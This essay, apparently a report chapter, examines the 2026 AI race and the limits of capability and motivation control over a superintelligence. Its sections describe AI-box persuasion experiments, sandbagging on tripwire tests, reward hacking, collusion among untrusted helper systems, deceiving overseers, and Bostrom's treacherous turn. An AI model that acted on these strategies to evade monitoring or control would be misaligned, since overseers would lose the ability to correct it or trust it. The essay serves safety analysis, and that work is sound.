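The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the causes of developers' hurry. His model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period. A common limit on the computing power each may use to make models more capable would extend it to 69 months. Gan assumes that the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under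 that assumption, the limit lowers the chance to about 4%.

Companies in the model rush because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. Gan finds that removing the prize before dealing with the shared danger closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. At a starting risk of 25%, it closes 69%. Devoting more resources to safety research is a weaker remedy. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, against 5% in the basic case, the racing risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

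Gan counts danger only until the end of this period. He supposes the danger might end then because a very capable AI that is still under control could help align its successors. If it couldn't, slowing down would add less safety than his figures suggest.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

Anthropic has changed its promises under competitive pressure. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. By June the company was advocating a pause, but only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under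 the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026).

In the same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter suggests that the signatories would prefer to move more slowly but don't feel able to do so alone.

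Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI was already speeding up its own development. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also made him fear that, within six to twelve months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He wrote that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did, but that limits on speed would need coordination among companies and then among governments.

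Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, it can lower the risk somewhat but doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

A private agreement on speed would be legally risky, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Whatever the courts decide, companies have a reason to leave the kind of common rule that Gan's model favours to governments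 rather than negotiate it themselves.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gives the best argument against treating competition as purely harmful, which he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies take much more interest in that practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The mechanism seems plausible for practices that recruits can see and that are easy to adopt, but it's less likely to persuade a competitor to accept months of delay.

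Amodei then said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than 14 days, perhaps 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for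 the first time that month.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is close to worthless, as he writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If it takes six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its systems, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. Häggström considers even this optimistic, since it assumes that the company makes no other progress during each wait. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whether or not competitors do the same.

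Amodei replies in effect that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. In the race model, that last concern would count as enmity. A developer that dreads a rival's success has a reason to accept more risk to prevent it.

Häggström's essay is part of a wider debate about SURA, the proposal that AI companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scott Alexander wrote against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin wrote critical replies. The race models give some support to each side. If the leader in the 2013 model dropped out of a race with three or more teams that knew each other's capabilities, the second team would take the lead by the same average margin, leaving the world in about as much danger as before. That counts against the claim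 that a careful company must stay in front to keep everyone safe, although the model assumes that all the teams are equally careful, which Anthropic would deny. In Gan's model, when one company restrains itself, its rivals slow down somewhat, so restraint helps, but much less than a rule that binds everyone. Supporters of a unilateral stop hope most that the shock would change what governments do, and neither model includes this effect.

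Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are worried that their employers are not trying hard enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that those models proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the people interviewed think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

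OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Mills's sources are anonymous and probably not typical of all staff. Still, a company that withholds a model from sale gives up revenue for the sake of caution, though it slows down much less if it keeps using the model to build the next one. That internal use also gives it the hidden lead that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, makes restraint harder for everyone.

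Competition between states could weaken restraint further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who found lagging behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control.

### People who would give control away

Some people might not want to keep control. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and heirs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued in a 2023 talk titled *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. A developer who agreed with them would have little reason to keep a superintelligence under human command permanently.

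A more limited idea is to hand decisions over to trusted AI systems, and AI leaders quarrelled publicly over it in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), Mills described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent systems. Mills reported that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

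Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the dispute conflates the question of whether machines should govern people with the question of how much of people's work and decision-making machines should do on their own. The executives involved all reject government by machine, at least in public, and all sell products that take over more work and decisions.

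A developer that wants to hand power to a superintelligent system would usually still need to control it first, because people can't sensibly trust a system with power until they can shape and check its aims. Such a developer would therefore have the usual reasons to try, though it might stop trying sooner than others would like. The exception is someone who would accept a successor whatever its aims, and there is little sign that anyone with that view runs a leading company.

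### Letting AI build AI

A more common reason to give up control is to go faster. Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that the leading companies intend to reduce human oversight just as their systems become more capable. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Over six months, the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems for its own staff grew a hundredfold. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

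Piper describes where this is likely to lead. Hundreds of thousands of AI agents do the research, and other AI systems write the reports that people read about the results. Each new model speeds up the work, so the next report arrives before anyone has finished reading the last. People do not have enough attention to monitor so many agents, and in time they may no longer understand the work well enough to judge it. She quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

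The companies acknowledge the danger and have several answers. OpenAI expects automated research to produce models that improve human welfare. Amodei thinks well-directed AI systems will be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. AI systems could also do much of the research needed to keep control, which was the idea behind OpenAI's Superalignment plan. Automation also comes in degrees, and companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently without losing control as a result. Amodei opposes only the most extreme form, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks models may soon be capable of this and that any company would be unwise to allow it. His waiting period is meant to stop automation before it reaches that point.

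Piper's title claims more than her evidence supports. A company that reads only summaries can still control the research by setting its goal, rationing the computing power and turning off the data centre. But it will turn off the data centre only if it notices that something is wrong, and under the plan it would depend on AI systems to notice. The summaries are trustworthy if the systems that write them are, but the company would have fewer and fewer independent ways to check. The companies are therefore planning to give up most of their oversight while keeping their authority. That might work if alignment research advances faster than capability research, but automation speeds up both.

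### Would an AI hesitate to build its successor?

An AI system that builds other AI systems is in some ways a developer too. If it cannot be sure of controlling a more capable successor, it may have the same reason to hesitate as people do. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Joshua Gans, 2018) presents an economic model of this, using Bostrom's example of a system whose only goal is to make paperclips.

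In Gans's model, stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. Anyone who switches on an AI has a control problem when three conditions hold:

1. The AI's interests differ from those of whoever switches it on.
2. The AI wants more resources than that agent, and everyone no stronger than that agent, holds between them.
3. The AI is more powerful than that agent.

The agent in these conditions need not be human. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. If the paperclip maker switched one on, that AI would put every resource it could get into acquiring more power, and would soon be strong enough to take the paperclip maker's resources as well. No paperclips would then be made, so the paperclip maker does better to leave the power-seeker off. It can still switch on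 AIs that do research, because these cannot seize anything and would avoid switching on power-seekers for the same reason. Gans concludes that such a system would restrain itself, getting resources only through voluntary trade, and that the people who made it could keep control.

One way this could fail, which Gans discusses, is that a superintelligent system might be much better than people at giving its successor the right goal. He replies that a power-seeking successor could never be certain it had finished its task, so it would keep accumulating power and come into conflict with its maker. This holds only if the successor values power or must keep guessing what its maker wants. If the paperclip maker could build a stronger system that cared about paperclips exactly as it does, their interests would be the same and the first condition would fail. That would solve the paperclip maker's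 own alignment problem without helping people.

A system might instead improve itself without creating a separate agent, and keep its original goal throughout. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible. If it is, the system has no successor that could threaten it, and the control problem returns in full. He presents his result as conditions that might give some assurance if they hold, and warns against complacency.

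The line between research and power is also less clear than the model requires. An AI that looks for flaws in software is doing research, but whoever gets the results can use them to break into other people's computers.

People's own conduct is another reason for doubt. The employees who signed the July letter believe they may be building something they cannot control, yet most of them have kept working. Gans's model includes no competitors, but a system that expected its developer to replace it, or a rival's system to overtake it, might decide that a successor it only partly trusted was better than none.

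## Can limits on what the system can do hold it, and at what cost?

If a developer resists the pressure to hurry and seriously tries to control the system, the most direct approach is capability control, which limits what the system can do without changing its motives. In Carlsmith's comparison between rogue and permitted options, most such limits lower *p*, the chance that a rogue attempt succeeds. Each of Bostrom's four methods assumes that the system cannot do something, and these assumptions become less safe as the system becomes more capable.

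### Boxing

Physical boxing puts the system on an isolated machine with no device that could act on the outside world. Informational boxing restricts what passes between the system and people. Danaher's IEET summary describes the extreme case, in which people would type in questions and the system could answer only yes or no.

Physical boxing depends on the builders knowing every way the machine can affect its surroundings. Engineers can usually close a gap once someone has pointed it out, but a superintelligence would be better than they are at finding unnoticed gaps. Bostrom worries that a box that looked solid would give its builders a false sense of security.

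Informational boxing assumes that the system cannot get what it wants through the people who read its output. According to the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Justin Corwin each tested this assumption by pretending to be a confined superintelligence and trying to talk a human guard into releasing it. Yudkowsky did this five times, with people who had approached him and who had to listen for at least two hours. Corwin did it 26 times, with people he had approached himself and no time limit. Both succeeded often, but not every time.

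This is weak evidence about real confinement, because the guards had nothing serious to lose and Yudkowsky has never published his transcripts. But the guards faced only a human player, and they knew what that player was trying to do.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would then be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

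Vernor Vinge considered a sped-up human mind the weaker kind of superhuman mind, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. A mind of higher quality than ours could differ from us more than any gain in speed would suggest.

Engineers can make the technical limits on a system more secure. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes software that provably limits a system to a narrow set of actions. This guarantee does not weaken as the system becomes more capable, but it does not cover what the system persuades people to do.

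### Incentives

Incentive methods leave the system able to act but give it a reason to cooperate. In Bostrom's most precise proposal, the system's only final goal is to collect reward tokens. These are secret strings of numbers that the developers create in advance, store securely and destroy if the system tries to seize them. The first token gives the system 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on.

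To see why this would work, suppose total satisfaction is 100 points, with 99 from the next token and 1 from all later tokens together. Suppose also that the system has a 1% chance of losing the next token if it cooperates and a 2% chance if it defects. Defecting then reduces the points it can expect from the next token by 0.99. It could gain far less than that from the later tokens, because by cooperating it could already expect to collect almost all of their 1 point. It therefore cooperates even if defecting would guarantee every later token.

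The proposal assumes that the developers can give the system this goal and no other, which already requires substantial motivation control. It also assumes that the system cannot find a rogue plan that is safer than cooperation. People issue the tokens, and they might make a mistake, fall ill or lose power to others who break the bargain. A system capable enough to remove those risks would have a reason to do so, and its precautions could be catastrophic for everyone else. Even if the bargain held, the developers would have to judge whether the work they were rewarding was any good.

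Carlsmith finds a similar limit to rewards in general. A system that was dominant enough could take over and get whatever people had offered it, so he expects bargains with AI systems to work best while the systems are still fairly weak.

### Stunting

A developer can also stunt the system by limiting its abilities. Bostrom argues that a lightly stunted system may be able to overcome its handicaps, while a heavily stunted one is just ordinary software. There may be a useful range between the two, but nobody knows how to find it in advance.

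Withholding knowledge seems more precise. A system that has studied only peptide chemistry should know nothing about governments or computer networks. This assumes the system cannot work out what its developers left out. Bostrom doubts this assumption, because a narrow set of data can contain indirect evidence about many other things, and a superintelligence might need very little evidence.

Abilities are also hard to separate. In the comments under *Superintelligence 13*, one reader proposed a system that would never learn certain subjects, including structured programming, chip design and genetic engineering. Another reader replied that the ability to understand and analyse structure is probably part of general intelligence. If so, a system that had never seen code might still learn programming quickly.

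According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers have many tools for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of today's systems. They have also made some progress in reducing particular hazardous abilities without damaging the systems' other abilities. But these methods are not always reliable, and the resulting systems are not always competitive.

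### Tripwires

A tripwire is an alarm that leads the developer to shut the project down. It limits how long a dangerous system can run, but it does not restrain the system while it is running.

Tripwires work only if the system cannot hide what they are meant to detect. A system that recognised an ability test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith suggests that developers could also predict a system's abilities from its training data and from what similar systems can do, and compare those predictions with the test results. But developers may not know which abilities to look for. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes a variation in which a system with an ability close to the danger level could also reach its own off-switch, although this works only if the system wants to switch itself off.

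An alarm is also useless if people ignore it. Bostrom expects developers to grow impatient with tripwires that keep halting their work, and competition would make them more impatient. After several false alarms, a team whose rival was only a few weeks behind would be tempted to raise the threshold for triggering the tripwire.

*Superintelligence 13* quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thinks Bostrom gives too little attention to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That would stop a system that ran in only one place, but somebody would first have to realise that it needed stopping. A tripwire is supposed to alert them.

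### The cost in usefulness

A perfectly isolated system is useless, and every useful output gives the system some influence over what happens next. For example, a developer could use just twenty yes-or-no answers from the system to choose the best of a million candidate drugs, but those answers would also let the system decide which of the drugs people made.

The danger depends on the list. If people have checked that every item is harmless, the worst the system can do is choose a poor one. If the system wrote the list itself, or if nobody can tell which items are harmful, its twenty answers could do a lot of damage. The safest arrangements therefore limit the system to choices that people already understand, which excludes much of what they would want a superintelligence for.

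Vinge thought this loss of ability would defeat control altogether. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their output and use it safely. Vinge replied that a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be clearly less able than one without them, and that people would favour the more dangerous machine because they compete with each other. He did not think laws would help, since a country that banned such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

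Vinge's argument assumes that safe rules greatly reduce a system's abilities and that people choose the most able system available. Neither is always true. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Most customers would prefer an agent that could not do that. Vinge's dilemma is more serious for restrictions whose benefit customers cannot see.

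Competition matters less if a restricted system can change the situation before a rival overtakes it. *Superintelligence 13* compares most capability control to slowing down AI research, because such control buys time without solving the problem and lets a less careful developer's system overtake the restricted one. But it adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted system might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one that shared people's goals, or could at least help people reach a more stable position. Vinge's conclusion would hold only if the restrictions removed the abilities the system needed to help in these ways.

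### Systems that answer and agents that act

One compromise is to build a system that only answers questions, often called an oracle, and leave every action to people. An agent carries out tasks itself, such as moving money, running programs or sending messages. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that if people knew superintelligence was only ten years away, they should build an oracle without internet access instead of a general-purpose agent.

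An oracle has fewer ways to affect the world, and people have time to think before they act on its answers. They can also put the same question to several differently built oracles and use the answer only if all the oracles agree. Many current uses of AI, such as looking up facts and summarising documents, need only an oracle.

But an oracle's answers still affect the world. If engineers ask an oracle to design a factory and then build it without understanding the design, the oracle has effectively built the factory. If the oracle has goals for what happens afterwards, it has a reason to choose its answers for their effects instead of their accuracy.

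One proposed design is meant to remove that reason. A random process sometimes hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the oracle cannot predict when. The developers score it only on the hidden answers, by comparing them with what later happens. An answer that nobody reads cannot manipulate anyone, so the oracle scores best by being accurate. This works for questions that events will settle, such as next month's price of copper. It is much less useful for questions such as how to build a safe reactor, because nobody will find out whether a hidden design works. The design also assumes that the oracle's only goal is a high score on the current question.

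Oracles are also slower than agents. An agent can take thousands of steps while a person reads one page, so developers are under pressure to let systems act for themselves. An oracle can also become an agent without anyone redesigning it. If its users follow every suggestion without checking, or connect its output to a program that carries them out automatically, people no longer make the decisions.

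### Strategies that people could not have devised

Boxes, tripwires and human checks on an oracle all depend on people anticipating or recognising a dangerous plan. Carlsmith argues that this is the central weakness of restricting a superintelligence's options. People cannot block its strategies in advance if no human could have thought of them, just as the builders of a sixteenth-century fortress had no reason to plan for aircraft. It may also have strategies that people would fail to recognise even while watching them happen, and so could not interrupt.

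Checking may also be too expensive to apply to everything the system does, or too slow to stop the damage. Suppose reviewers examine a random 10% of a system's actions and always recognise a bad one. If a rogue plan needs 50 bad actions, the chance that they miss all of them is only about half a per cent. A more capable system may need fewer bad actions, and if it needs only five, the chance rises to 59%.

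A developer could block such strategies by withholding the abilities they need, but the system would then, by definition, no longer be a superintelligence. Carlsmith concludes that people should be very sceptical of any safety plan that depends on robustly restricting a superintelligence's options, unless they have help from better-than-human AI systems that they can trust.

He still thinks limits matter, partly because superintelligence comes in degrees. Two systems might both be far better than any human at breaking into computers, yet only one might be able to defeat defences built by other AI systems.

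Limits are also more effective against the weaker systems that will come first. If people can at least detect every strategy available to a system, the central difficulty disappears. Carlsmith hopes that developers can keep roughly human-level systems too weak to disempower humanity but capable enough to improve its defences. He warns that these systems' abilities will probably be uneven, so one that is ordinary in most respects might still find a strategy that nobody detects.

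Finally, a limit can be useful even if it might fail. With the starting values in the earlier table of rogue and permitted options, the system went rogue once its chance of success passed about 64%. A barrier that reduced the chance from 90% to 60% would therefore change its decision, even though the system would still be more likely than not to succeed if it tried. Reducing the chance from 99% to 90% would not change the decision. Whether real barriers could reduce the chance enough depends on how fast *p* rises with the capability gap.

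### Limiting access and knowledge instead of intelligence

A developer that cannot limit everything has to choose. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues for limiting what a system can reach and what it knows, and gives less priority to limiting how intelligent it is. Luuk, a computational scientist at the drug company Pfizer, gives intelligence, knowledge and access scores between 0 and 1 and describes a system's impact on the world as

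intelligence × knowledge × access + knowledge × access + access

Luuk calls access "control", meaning the set of actions the system is able and permitted to carry out. The first term covers impact through new discoveries. The second covers impact through known procedures, which a system of modest intelligence could follow. The third covers impact through authority alone, as when a person of ordinary ability inherits a dictatorship.

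If intelligence, knowledge and access each score 1, the total is 3. Halving intelligence reduces the total to 2.5, halving knowledge to 2, and halving access to 1.5. These differences follow from how often each quantity appears in the formula, so they are not evidence that access matters most. Luuk presents the formula as a way to distinguish the three routes and does not claim that it is an exact law.

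The main argument is that a superintelligence would start with the knowledge of its time and would often have to test its ideas through physical experiments. Archimedes was brilliant, but he could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements it rests on. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A new drug needs years of trials, however clever its designer. Running many experiments in parallel helps, but it does not shorten a long trial, and some experiments cannot begin until others have finished.

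Luuk illustrates this with a simulation. An agent faces 100 ideas that could improve its abilities and, in most scenarios, another 300 or 900 that never could. It cannot test some ideas until it has confirmed others, and whether an idea helps may depend on which others it has already adopted. At each step the agent picks the best available idea with probability β, which stands for intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. β is 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a "superintelligent" one.

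A test takes 1 unit of time in digital settings and 100 in physical ones, whatever the agent's intelligence. In two scenarios, ten ideas that lead to many others also need authorisation, so testing one of them takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran each of the six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence and recorded how long the agent took to find every improvement it could reach.

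| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of knowledge at the start, no useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8× |
| 70% of knowledge at the start, 300 useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5× |
| Digital, 10% of knowledge, 900 useless ideas | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| The same with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical, 10% of knowledge, 900 useless ideas | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
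| The same with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

There is a simple reason why the speed-up never passes 9. If a fraction *r* of the available ideas would help, the agent's chance of choosing a helpful one is

β + (1 − β) × *r*

When *r* is 0.05, this comes to 0.905 for the superintelligent agent and 0.145 for the regular one, so the first finds helpful ideas about six times as fast. As *r* approaches zero, the ratio approaches nine. Luuk concludes that greater intelligence saves time on useless ideas but cannot shorten the tests. The authorisation rule also slowed the superintelligent agent proportionally much more than the regular one. In the digital setting, the rule made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent 1.6 times as long.

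These results support Luuk's recommendation less than they first seem to. The ceiling of 9 is the ratio between two levels of intelligence that Luuk chose, and nobody knows what the ratio would be between a superintelligence and a person. Against the weakest agent in the simulation, the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast. Authorisation also delayed it less in absolute terms, by 41 time units in the digital setting against about 56 for the regular agent, and it still finished far ahead.

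Limiting intelligence also caused longer delays than requiring authorisation. In the digital setting without authorisation, reducing β from 0.9 to 0.1 raised the time from 10.5 to 90.3, while requiring authorisation and keeping β at 0.9 raised it only to 51.5. The difference was larger in the physical setting. The two interventions aren't directly comparable, since a stricter authorisation rule would cause a longer delay, but the simulation doesn't show that intelligence is the wrong thing to limit.

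Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, but makes a practical argument for limits on access and knowledge. If a system improves itself very quickly, no operator could reduce its intelligence in time, so these limits must already be in place. If it improves slowly, they will have time to work too. Luuk adds that a less intelligent system is less useful and could still do harm by following known procedures or using authority people had given it. This is a reasonable case for limiting access early, but a developer can also limit intelligence early by not training a more capable system.

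The evidence on whether limiting a system's knowledge slows it down is mixed. The superintelligent agent that started with 10% of the knowledge in the digital setting finished sooner than the one that started with 70% and faced 300 useless ideas. Those scenarios also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. Luuk mentions a separate test in which less knowledge did cause delay, but doesn't publish the data.

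The simulation leaves out several things that could help a real superintelligence. Its agent cannot invent a faster kind of experiment, and Luuk calls this fixed test time the model's strongest assumption. The agent also cannot learn by reasoning alone or combine earlier discoveries into new ones, and it has no competitors. Most importantly, it cannot get around the authorisation rule. The simulation therefore shows how much delay such a rule causes when it is always followed, but the dispute about superintelligence is largely about whether the system could evade it.

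Luuk accepts that the argument is weakest where everything happens on computers, because tests there are fast and no physical step separates a decision from its effect. The proposed solution is to add a physical step, such as a key that a person has to turn, or to require several people to approve a dangerous action independently. An AI that deceived one of them would still need the others' approval. These safeguards cause delay, and Luuk expects companies to resist them because companies want their systems to have wide access and as few approval steps as possible.

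### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

Stopping a superintelligence would not necessarily take another superintelligence, even if people could not anticipate or recognise its strategies. A prison can hold someone much cleverer than its guards, because the walls work even if nobody understands the prisoner's plan. An isolated machine that nobody consulted might hold a superintelligence in the same way. If an action really requires a physical key that the system cannot reach or persuade anyone to turn, greater intelligence won't enable the system to take that action.

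One argument against relying on limits is that every complex system of safeguards has a flaw somewhere, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk concedes that if this were true, limits on access would ultimately be futile and only alignment would remain. But the superintelligence would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on how people had built the particular safeguards, as well as on its intelligence. The argument is more persuasive when people are using the system for important work, because they then have to let some of its output through.

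Carlsmith comes closer to accepting the claim. He expects that reliably blocking a superintelligence's strategies would take better-than-human skill at foreseeing them or spotting them in progress. But many weaker or more specialised AI systems, working with people, could provide that skill without the help of another superintelligence, and one generation of trusted systems could help build the checks for the next. The overseers also have an advantage, because recognising a dangerous action is often easier than thinking of every possible one beforehand.

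Those helpers must be trustworthy, meaning they are not secretly working against the developer's safety efforts. Untrusted helpers might deliberately approve a dangerous action or leave a weakness in the defences. Developers can try to stop AI systems from colluding, but a superintelligence might be better at colluding than people are at preventing it. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted help against a superintelligence "extremely dicey".

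Developers would also need trustworthy helpers to find out whether the limits work. They usually test defences by asking a team to attack them, but a failed attack by people is weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too. A convincing test would need attackers about as capable as the superintelligence who were really trying to succeed. If those attackers were AI systems with hidden aims, they might hold back and report that the defences were sound.

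## Can developers shape what the system wants?

A developer that needs trustworthy AI helpers to contain a superintelligence must first know how to make an AI system trustworthy. This requires motivation control, the ability to shape what a system wants. If developers could do this reliably, the system would choose the permitted option even when a rogue plan was almost certain to succeed.

### What training changes

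Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable weights and train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the errors, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce them. Later, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers also train the model on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that passes a list of tests.

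These methods mostly score what the model produces. If two different aims would lead to the same output in every training case, the scores cannot distinguish between them, although one may be easier for the network to learn.

Testing has the same weakness. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has the wrong aims, and the system then passes 1,000 tests. If a system with the wrong aims would have a 1% chance of failing each test, the chance that this one has them falls to about 1 in 54,000. If a system with the wrong aims would pass every test, the chance is still 30%.

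A developer might build a superintelligence to run care homes, wanting it to make the residents happy, but end up with a system that has the wrong aims.

### The stated goal is wrong

The developer might describe the goal badly, so that the system achieves it as stated but in a way the developer never intended. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. One of his examples, described in Danaher's IEET summary, is the goal of making people smile. The care-home developer imagines jokes and family visits, but the system finds it more efficient to paralyse the residents' faces in a permanent grin. If the developer forbids direct interference with facial muscles, the system can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the developer changes the goal to making residents happy, the system can put electrodes in their pleasure centres.

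A superintelligence whose goal is to make people smile would probably know exactly what its developer meant. But it would have a reason to care about what the developer meant only when doing so helped it produce smiles.

A more modest goal doesn't clearly help. Suppose the system only has to make 100 residents smile. Bostrom argues that it could never be completely certain it had succeeded, so it would have a reason to keep adding cameras and computers to check, which he calls infrastructure profusion. The developer could tell it to stop once it was 95% sure, but Bostrom replies that it might still reach 95% by a method no person would choose. His reply shows that such a method is possible, not that it is likely, and Danaher admits to not knowing what to make of so many possibilities.

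Danaher also mentions a critic, Richard Loosemore, who objects that the problem assumes a particular style of AI. Today's models partly support this objection, because they have learned from human writing and usually interpret a request to cheer somebody up much as a person would. But developers still state goals when they decide how to score a model in training, and a model can meet those goals without doing what the developers intended. For example, a model scored on passing tests can exploit a flaw in the tests instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

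### The learned goal is different

Now suppose the developer scores the system correctly. Staff interview the residents and give a high score only when they judge that the residents are happy, and during training the staff are always right. A system that wants the residents to be happy will score well, but so will one that wants the staff to *believe* the residents are happy, because the easiest way for a fairly weak system to convince the staff is to make the residents happy.

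The two aims lead to different behavior when the system becomes more capable. It might then be able to coach the residents before each interview, or sedate the unhappy ones. Its aim would not have changed, but it would have found an easier way to achieve it.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended. In a simple case from 2023, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the player often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

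Game designers can solve that problem by putting the coin in different places during training. The care-home developer could add cases in which the system fooled the staff, and give those a low score. But somebody would have to notice that the staff had been fooled, which gets harder as the system gets better at fooling them.

### The system behaves well only while it is weak

A system that wants the staff to believe residents are happy might also come to understand how its developer would respond to its behavior. If it sedates someone today, the developer may find out and retrain it. If it runs the homes kindly, it keeps its aim, and the developer gives it more homes to run. The system therefore does better to behave well until it controls enough staff, money and computers that nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls the point at which it stops behaving well the treacherous turn. Such a system,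 he writes, would pretend to care what its programmers meant "until it gets a decisive strategic advantage."

Such deception requires more than a wrong goal. The system must also care about what happens after training, know that people are testing it, expect a better opportunity later, and keep up the deception. The video-game player met none of these conditions, and a system could cause harm through a misgeneralised goal without deceiving anyone.

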